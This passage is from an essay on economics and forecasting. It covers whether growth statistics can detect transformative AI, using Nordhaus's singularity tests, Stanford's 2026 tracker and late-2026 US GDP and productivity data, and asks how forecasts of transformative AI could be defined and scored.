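In his model, companies produce goods with labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. The growth of output is

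*g*(*Y*) = *α* × [*g*(*A*) + *g*(*K*)] + (1 − *α*) × *g*(*L*),

where *α* is capital's share of income, *g*(*A*) is the rate at which capital improves, and *g*(*K*) and *g*(*L*) are the growth rates of capital and labour. What happens to *α* depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how readily companies replace workers with capital when capital gets cheaper. If it is above one, they spend a growing share of their budgets on capital, and *α* rises towards 1. Labour then stops holding growth back, as in Trammell and Korinek's account, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, *α* falls and further improvements in computing eventually hardly matter.

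Growth in the model explodes after about 70 years if the elasticity is 1.25, labour is constant and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

Nordhaus's 2015 paper applied seven tests to American data, and five were negative. The published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), used six tests. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) updated three of those six and dropped the rest.

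| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped: hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
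| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could move either way |
| Information capital becomes most of the capital stock | Positive, but over 100 years away | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | Negative | Dropped: no regular data |

Nordhaus got his dates by extending trends in a straight line. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. A straight line is a poor way to predict an acceleration because it assumes that nothing will speed up. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes. Another took the tests as real evidence against an early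 singularity but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon.

The 2015 version of Nordhaus's test for hidden growth appears to contain an error. Consumers' spending on information technology was about 2.5% of GDP. If statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.25 points, rather than the 0.025 Nordhaus gives. Even 0.25 points is far too little to hide a singularity.

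The capital-output test shows how much the interpretation of an indicator depends on theory. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output as a singularity approached. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks this might happen early on, but that each machine would eventually produce so much that the ratio of capital to output would fall. An economist could therefore take a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity under Nordhaus's theory, or as a sign of one under the Lab's.

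Stanford's tracker has twelve indicators. For each, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold it flat from its 2010 level, and simulate the range of values that ordinary fluctuations could produce. A recent value at or above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

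Six of the twelve indicators reached the 80th percentile, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. But several of them overlap, and the method is biased towards indicators that were already rising. The two strong indicators, capital's share and the share of software and research in the capital stock, continued upward trends that began long before ChatGPT. Their recent increases might reflect AI, or just more of whatever caused the earlier rise.

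The most revealing indicator that Stanford added may be the share of electronics spending that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines could build more machines with no human labour, possibly while the wider economy was still growing normally. In July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

High real interest rates are another early sign. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Rates were somewhat high in July, which Stanford counted as mild evidence, though rates also rise for many other reasons.

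Corporate investment also indicates what companies expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. It argues that spending this much would risk bankruptcy unless profits grew to match, which suggests that the companies expect them to. This is good evidence of what executives believe, but executives can be wrong. British investors lost heavily on railway shares in the 1840s, even though railways went on to change the economy.

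### The American economy in late 2026

Stanford's July assessment came before a strong summer. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months.

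AI contributed to this, at least through construction. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI buildout and software. But a data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not it later proves useful, so growth of this kind reflects how much companies are investing in AI more than what AI can do for them. The economist Jason Furman estimated that spending on data centres and related capital produced roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article published in The Nightly.

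One quarter's growth is also weak evidence of a lasting change. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter, made while the quarter was still in progress. BEA also revises its official figures considerably. It first put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gave second-quarter growth as 1.5%, which it has since revised to 2.2%.

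Productivity is closer to what Nordhaus wanted to measure. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The year-on-year figure is the better guide, and it is close to the long-run average of about 2%.

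Economists do not even agree on how fast productivity grew in 2025. Brynjolfsson estimated 2.7%, which would suggest a boom, while the Economist article in The Nightly estimated 1.9%, which would suggest an ordinary year.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) tries to separate trend from noise with a statistical model of past periods of fast and slow productivity growth. Using labour productivity up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% probability that the economy is in a fast period. Using total factor productivity, which also accounts for the equipment people work with, it gives 21%. The gap suggests that workers have more and better equipment, but that the economy has not yet become much more efficient at using its labour and equipment.

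The bank's economists found a similar gap for the 1990s boom. The boom was already under way by 1997, but with data only up to that year, the model gave a much lower probability that it had begun than it does with later data. Forecasters at the time had even less information, because statisticians had not yet revised the figures.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects the comparison with the 1990s boom. In the 1990s hours worked rose and output rose faster, whereas recent productivity gains have come with falling hours, as they did in 2009. That is a fair reason not to call the present a second internet boom, but it is weaker evidence against transformative AI, because AI that replaced workers would also reduce hours while output grew. Output was also falling in 2009, unlike now.

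Employment data show where such replacement might be starting. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread displacement, but an AI employment gap of 19% for young workers. An earlier update (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had diverged between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Employment trends were correlated with the use of AI to automate work, but not with its use to assist people. Workers of that age made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a large change in their employment would barely affect the total. The correlation could also have other causes, such as companies cutting back after hiring too many programmers.

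How long a change in growth takes to detect depends mainly on its size. Suppose quarterly growth rates typically differ from their average by two percentage points. A lasting rise in growth from 2% to 3% would take about 16 quarters, or four years, to reach twice the standard error. A jump to 20% would be obvious in the first quarter. The figures for late 2026 therefore rule out explosive growth in the United States now, but they can't distinguish a normal economy from one in the first years of a gradual acceleration. They also cover only one country, while the growth definition concerns the whole world.

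### Preparing without certainty

A more abrupt transition would be easier to recognise but would leave less time to respond. If the growth rate doubled every year, a government that waited for 10% growth before acting would have one year before it reached 20%. If the rate took twenty years to double, the government would have twenty years, but it would also have spent much longer unsure whether anything had changed.

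In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of controlling a new technology. Early on, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and households depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. With AI, changing course could become this difficult before economic statistics show any effect, if a small group gains lasting power or companies hand important decisions to systems they can't easily replace.

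Preparation also takes time. Suppose a government needs five years to set up a retraining programme, and clear evidence appears two years before large job losses. To have the programme ready in time, the government would have to start three years before that evidence appeared.

Waiting for certainty is therefore a mistake when preparation is cheap. A programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of losses if transformative AI arrived is worth paying for if the probability of arrival is above 2%. Better statistics, AI safety research and emergency plans are probably worth funding on this basis. The decision is much harder for expensive measures. If a long pause in AI development cost $10 trillion and would prevent $20 trillion of losses, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above 50%, and by the time the evidence justified a probability that high, the systems might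 already be in use.

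## Whether a forecast of transformative AI can be judged right or wrong

A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for transformative AI needs to know how likely it is to arrive. Forecasters disagree about that, and to judge whose forecasts were better, people would have to agree on whether it had arrived. Critics say the term "transformative AI" is too vague for people to agree on that.

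The complaint covers three separate faults. One is that a word can have **borderline cases**, where it is unclear whether the word applies. Everyone knows what rain is, but people could disagree about whether ten minutes of drizzle counts. They could also disagree about whether a transition four-fifths as large as the industrial revolution is "comparable" to it.

Two forecasts can also use the same words but mean different things. One forecaster may use "transformative AI" for a system that could change the world and another for the change itself, and "arrives" could refer to any of four dates.

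A claim may also be clear in meaning but impossible to judge because the facts are unavailable. "It rained in Leeds on 3 May 912" is precise, but no record could settle it. People living under a new dictatorship can't observe whether it will last a thousand years, and people in the early years of a transition can't observe which technology historians will credit for it.

Forecasters can settle borderline cases by drawing a line, even an arbitrary one, and if a term has several meanings, they can choose one. But no wording will make evidence available sooner. Forecasters can only substitute something they can observe in time, and it may turn out differently from the outcome they care about.

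### What forecasters require of a question

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, wants questions clear enough for anyone to settle later without asking the forecaster what they meant. One way to test a question is to imagine a clairvoyant who can see every future fact but makes no judgement calls. The clairvoyant could answer whether the World Bank will report world output above $200 trillion for 2040, but not whether AI will have brought about a "comparable" transition by then. Tetlock and Karger set up their expert panel because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

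Tournaments often use the Brier score, which is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If one person gives transformative AI a 10% chance and another gives it 60%, they score 0.81 and 0.16 if it arrives, and 0.01 and 0.36 if it doesn't. Judges who can't agree on whether it arrived can't say who did better.

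Even with a perfect rule for deciding whether transformative AI has arrived, a single outcome would be weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose everyone agrees in 2036 that it has not arrived. Someone who had given it a 10% chance of arriving by then would have put 90% on that outcome, and someone who had given it 1% would have put 99% on it, so the result would hardly favour either forecast. Judging a forecaster requires a record of many settled forecasts, and Karnofsky acknowledged in 2021 that he had no clearly relevant record.

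Forecasting questions that people can settle quickly tend to matter less. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this trade-off between rigour and relevance and suggests two ways to ease it. One is to forecast several early signs, each closely correlated with the distant outcome but only weakly with the others, so that every sign adds information. In 2015, experts nominated three such signs for a scenario in which rapid progress in AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040.

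Another suggestion is reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the event is decades away. In theory, the best way for a team to predict the other's forecast is to think carefully about the question. But two teams with the same misconception would predict each other's forecasts well and still be wrong about the event.

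### The exchange of 2021

In 2021 Karnofsky summarised several reports that tried to forecast the year by which someone would develop transformative AI. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution objected that nobody could settle such forecasts, and that it made little sense to talk about "the year" when it was so unclear what would count.

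Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and that he couldn't simply hand it to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. But he thought it pointed to something important, and he had not seen a better way to do so. He also thought most people could get a pretty good idea of what he meant. The critic doubted this, because existing software arguably met the definition already, and considered "transformative AI" little clearer than "advanced AI". The critic also asked why a term unsuitable for superforecasters was suitable for forecasting one number.

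In his 2016 post, Karnofsky listed vague concepts among the features he associated with developments that are nearly impossible to forecast. He also left people to apply the three tests by their own judgement, so two careful people could reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Tetlock's standard is meant to prevent such disagreements.

The critic is right that nobody could fairly settle a bet on the exact year, but the forecasts still have some content. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to futures that nearly everyone would call transformed by 2060, 15% to futures that people would argue about, and 55% to futures that nearly everyone would call untransformed. The probability of transformative AI is then between 30% and 45%, depending on where one draws the line. In general,

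P(clear cases) ≤ P(transformative AI) ≤ P(clear cases) + P(borderline cases).

Borderline cases therefore do little harm if they are improbable. But that doesn't help when people mean different things by the term, because they will then disagree about which cases are clear. The computer age, for example, is clearly a comparable transition if one measures the level of output, but clearly not if one measures the growth rate.

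Other terms have similar problems. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post about which events to forecast, criticises both AGI and transformative AI as vague, and says an AI system's generality matters less than what it can do. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would be a more precise target, but he expects them to arrive after the events people should be preparing for. He would prefer a target that is useful, concrete and easy to forecast, and that perhaps depends only on the AI itself, but he admits he has no answer. Some of these aims conflict, because an event is usually worth forecasting for its effects, which depend on more than the AI.

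Stein-Perlman also recommends telling survey respondents whether to forecast when something happens or when it becomes feasible, and whether to assume no catastrophe happens first. This would reduce the confusion between meanings without requiring a new term.

### Ord's defence of a vague target

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends vague terms with a story about hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. From the ground, they can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud and to bring cameras for the view above it. During the climb, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered the cloud. Ord thinks the concept of AGI is similarly useful from a distance but much less so close up. He thought it was already debatable in early 2026 whether AI had reached AGI.

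For planning, Ord uses the point at which AI dramatically changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. But his own forecast is for AI that is both powerful enough to take over and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could therefore reach the point he uses for planning long before it meets both conditions in his forecast. His median date for meeting both is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

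A commenter objected that Ord's examples differed from one another and were each vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, and it is unclear how to tell permanently unemployable people from unemployed ones. Ord agreed, but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which was to find out how long people had to solve problems such as making AI safe. A precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, would require a second forecast of how that milestone related to the deadline.

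Ord also pointed out that forecasters could get stuck on the last 1% of those jobs. Employers might keep some human workers for legal reasons or because customers wanted a personal relationship, and the milestone would then remain unmet even if AI had already changed everything that mattered for planning. This is a strong argument against treating precision as the only goal, but Ord's alternative also has a serious weakness, because only an actual takeover would show conclusively that AI could take over from humanity.

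One reader of *Broad Timelines* suggested learning from how historians give exact dates to eras without clear boundaries. Such dates could help people describe a transition consistently afterwards, but historians chose 1760 as the start of the industrial revolution knowing what came next. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Ord, lists common mistakes, including using the same words to forecast very different things. Better definitions can correct that mistake even if they leave some borderline cases.

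### Growth thresholds as rules

Some forecasters have replaced the historical comparison with a figure that statisticians will publish. On the prediction market Manifold, the answer to the question *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is yes if inflation-adjusted gross world product in any year before 2027 exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. The main data sources are the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations. Traders put the chance at 3%.

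The rule compares output with its earlier peak, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and output returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by 43% without exceeding the old peak.

The rule doesn't mention AI, so a boom caused entirely by cheap energy would also count. It also leaves some room for judgement, because the question's author may exclude figures that seem unreliable. If one acceptable institution reported growth of 31% and another reported 28%, the answer would be yes.

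The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* uses the same 130% threshold, with a deadline of 1 January 2043. Caplan, an economist, has bet that output will not exceed the threshold, and forecasters gave him an 84% chance of winning. A different test is whether world output will double within four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year. One year of 31% growth followed by three years of 3% would pass the 130% test and fail the doubling test, while four years of 20% growth would do the opposite.

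Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) keeps the broader term. Longterm Wiki says the question is about AI that can compress decades of progress into years. In February 2026 the median forecast was May 2040, while the median forecast on a separate question, when world output will exceed 130% of its earlier peak, was October 2059. The two questions had different numbers of forecasters, but the 19-year gap suggests that forecasters don't equate transformative AI with explosive growth.

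Forecasters can also use conditional questions to turn a forecast of AI's abilities into one of economic growth. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether growth will reach 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI arrives, and forecasters put the chance at 58%. Growth that fast would still not prove that AI had caused it.

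### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about long-range dangers. A survey at the end included AI, and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives its definitions and results:

- **Transformative AI** was any scenario in which real world GDP in a year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any full earlier year.
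- **AGI** was any scenario in which cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or in which AI powers a comparably profound transformation.

In these forecasts, transformative AI is defined by growth above 15%, with no mention of AI, while the definition of AGI includes a profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and transformative AI a 3.75% chance. AI could transform the world profoundly without pushing growth above 15%, and that would count as AGI but not as transformative AI. The gap between the two forecasts therefore doesn't show that superforecasters expected AGI to leave the world largely unchanged.

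Forecasters also gave inconsistent answers even when the growth threshold was precise. Superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 when the survey called it transformative AI, but a 3% chance by 2100 when the survey didn't use that label. A longer period can't make an event less likely. The experts' answers were even less consistent, at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. People may have responded partly to the word "transformative", or given little thought to such small probabilities.

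Hadshar also put the superforecasters' predictions about computing into Cotra's model. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra used 2.5 years for both. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and a median date of around 2090, about forty years later than Cotra's original forecast.

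That 35% can be consistent with the superforecasters' own 3.75%, because Cotra's model concerns affordable computation, while the survey asked about economic growth. Someone could accept the 35% and still arrive at 3.75% by believing that affordable computation had only about an 11% chance of producing such growth by 2070. Hadshar also thinks the superforecasters would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. The two percentages can't show how much of the gap comes from different events and how much from different beliefs about AI.

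Forecasts of inputs, such as spending on training runs, were much easier to check. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and Hadshar reported in 2023 that this was already too low. Such results can show who understands trends in computing, but not who is right about whether AI will transform the economy.

### Asking a panel to decide

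Another way to settle borderline cases is to appoint judges. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100.

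A panel could judge in the same way whether AI has met Karnofsky's definition. A majority vote would settle the forecast, so the panel would not need a sharp line between transitions comparable to the industrial revolution and lesser ones. Its members might still interpret the definition differently, and they would have no more evidence about the distant future than anyone else.

A forecast of a vote is also not the same as a forecast of the event. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, gives an example involving "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid, and with 20% probability if it weren't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

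0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36,

or 36%, well above the person's own 23%.

The survey actually asked what *share* of the panel would choose "rapid". The first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. After criticism from titotal and another forum user, the institute corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose that scenario. The institute had wanted a question it could later score. titotal proposes also asking people for their own beliefs, even though nobody can score those answers. That seems right, because a government wants to know what experts expect to happen more than how they expect one another to vote.

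### Three worlds, scored by each definition

Three imagined worlds show how much depends on the wording.

In the dictatorship scenario, one government rules the world permanently and relies on AI for policing, administration and military command. People still do most jobs, science advances at the same pace as before, and the economy grows by 3% a year.

In a hypothetical boom, AI and cheap fusion power together make the world economy grow by just over 30% a year for ten years. If either were missing, there would be no boom. AI did not help invent the fusion reactors, it can do less than half of the work people did in 2016, and it is too limited to seize power. Technology improves no faster than before.

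In one hypothetical case, a company builds AI that can do nearly all human work more cheaply than people, and that could overpower humanity if it had the wrong goals. Every government bans its use, the ban holds, and economic growth stays at 3%.

| Definition | Dictatorship | Boom | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's one sentence | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Karnofsky's three tests | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
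| Cotra's tenfold growth, if people use the software wherever profitable | No | Disputed | Yes, if "profitable" ignores the ban |
| World output above 130% of its earlier peak | No | Yes | No |
| Radically transformative AI | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Ord's threshold | Only with "or" | No | Only with "or" |

The definitions give conflicting results for every one of these worlds. For the dictatorship, the main reason is that the growth rules do not depend on who holds power. The dictatorship would also be hard to classify in practice. In the story, the regime is permanent by assumption, but a real observer ten years after the conquest would not know that and might have to wait centuries to find out.

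Everyone could know the growth figures for the boom and still disagree about whether AI was the main driver, since neither AI nor fusion would have been enough alone. This disagreement doesn't affect the 130% rule, which applies whatever the cause. But the rule has a sharp cutoff: growth of exactly 30% every year would never meet it, because it requires *exceeding* 130% of the earlier peak.

With the ban in place, AI can meet definitions that require only ability or potential, such as the jobs test and the highest level in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, but not those that require an effect, such as Karnofsky's sentence. Someone worried about AI safety would probably want to count this world as having transformative AI, since the ban might one day fail.

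Because of these differences, a forecaster could truthfully report very different probabilities of transformative AI without changing their mind about the future. Suppose they give the dictatorship a 5% chance, the boom 10%, the ban 15%, and a world with no transformative AI by any definition 70%. Their probability of transformative AI is 5% or 15% under Karnofsky's sentence, 20% or 30% under the three tests, and 10% under the 130% rule.

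### When a vague forecast is good enough

Whether the vagueness of the threshold matters depends on the decision. Ord considered writing a book that would take about five years to have much effect. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If the chance were anywhere from 10% to 30% under other readings of the threshold, the book would still keep 70–90% of its value. The vagueness would change the decision only if another project were almost exactly as good.

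Vagueness is much more harmful when a decision depends on a threshold within the disputed range. Suppose a pause in AI development is worthwhile only if transformative AI is more than 50% likely by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts on average gave an electricity-sized impact by 2040 a probability above 50% and an agriculture-sized impact a probability below 50%. A government that called both impacts "transformative" could justify pausing or not pausing by choosing the meaning it preferred. It would first have to decide which impact the pause was meant to address.

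People using a forecast can check whether their decision would be the same under each reasonable meaning of "transformative AI". If so, they can act without agreeing on a definition. Otherwise, they should choose the meaning that fits their purpose. For example, a ministry planning unemployment benefits needs a forecast of which jobs AI will actually take over, while a regulator deciding whether to keep a ban needs to know what the banned systems could do.

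The period in which people could dispute whether the threshold had been crossed also has to be short compared with the uncertainty about the date. Ord's 80% interval covers almost a century, so a few years of dispute would make little difference to it, but they would make a forecast for 2027 or 2028 almost useless. Short-range forecasts therefore need more specific milestones, such as Lifland and colleagues' Superhuman AI Researcher.

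Forecasters can still make long-range forecasts more accountable by publishing examples in advance of what would and wouldn't count. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2045 could say that the dictatorship and the boom would count and the ban would not, and list the signs they expect to see by 2030. People might disagree about unforeseen cases in 2045, but the forecaster could no longer choose a convenient definition later.
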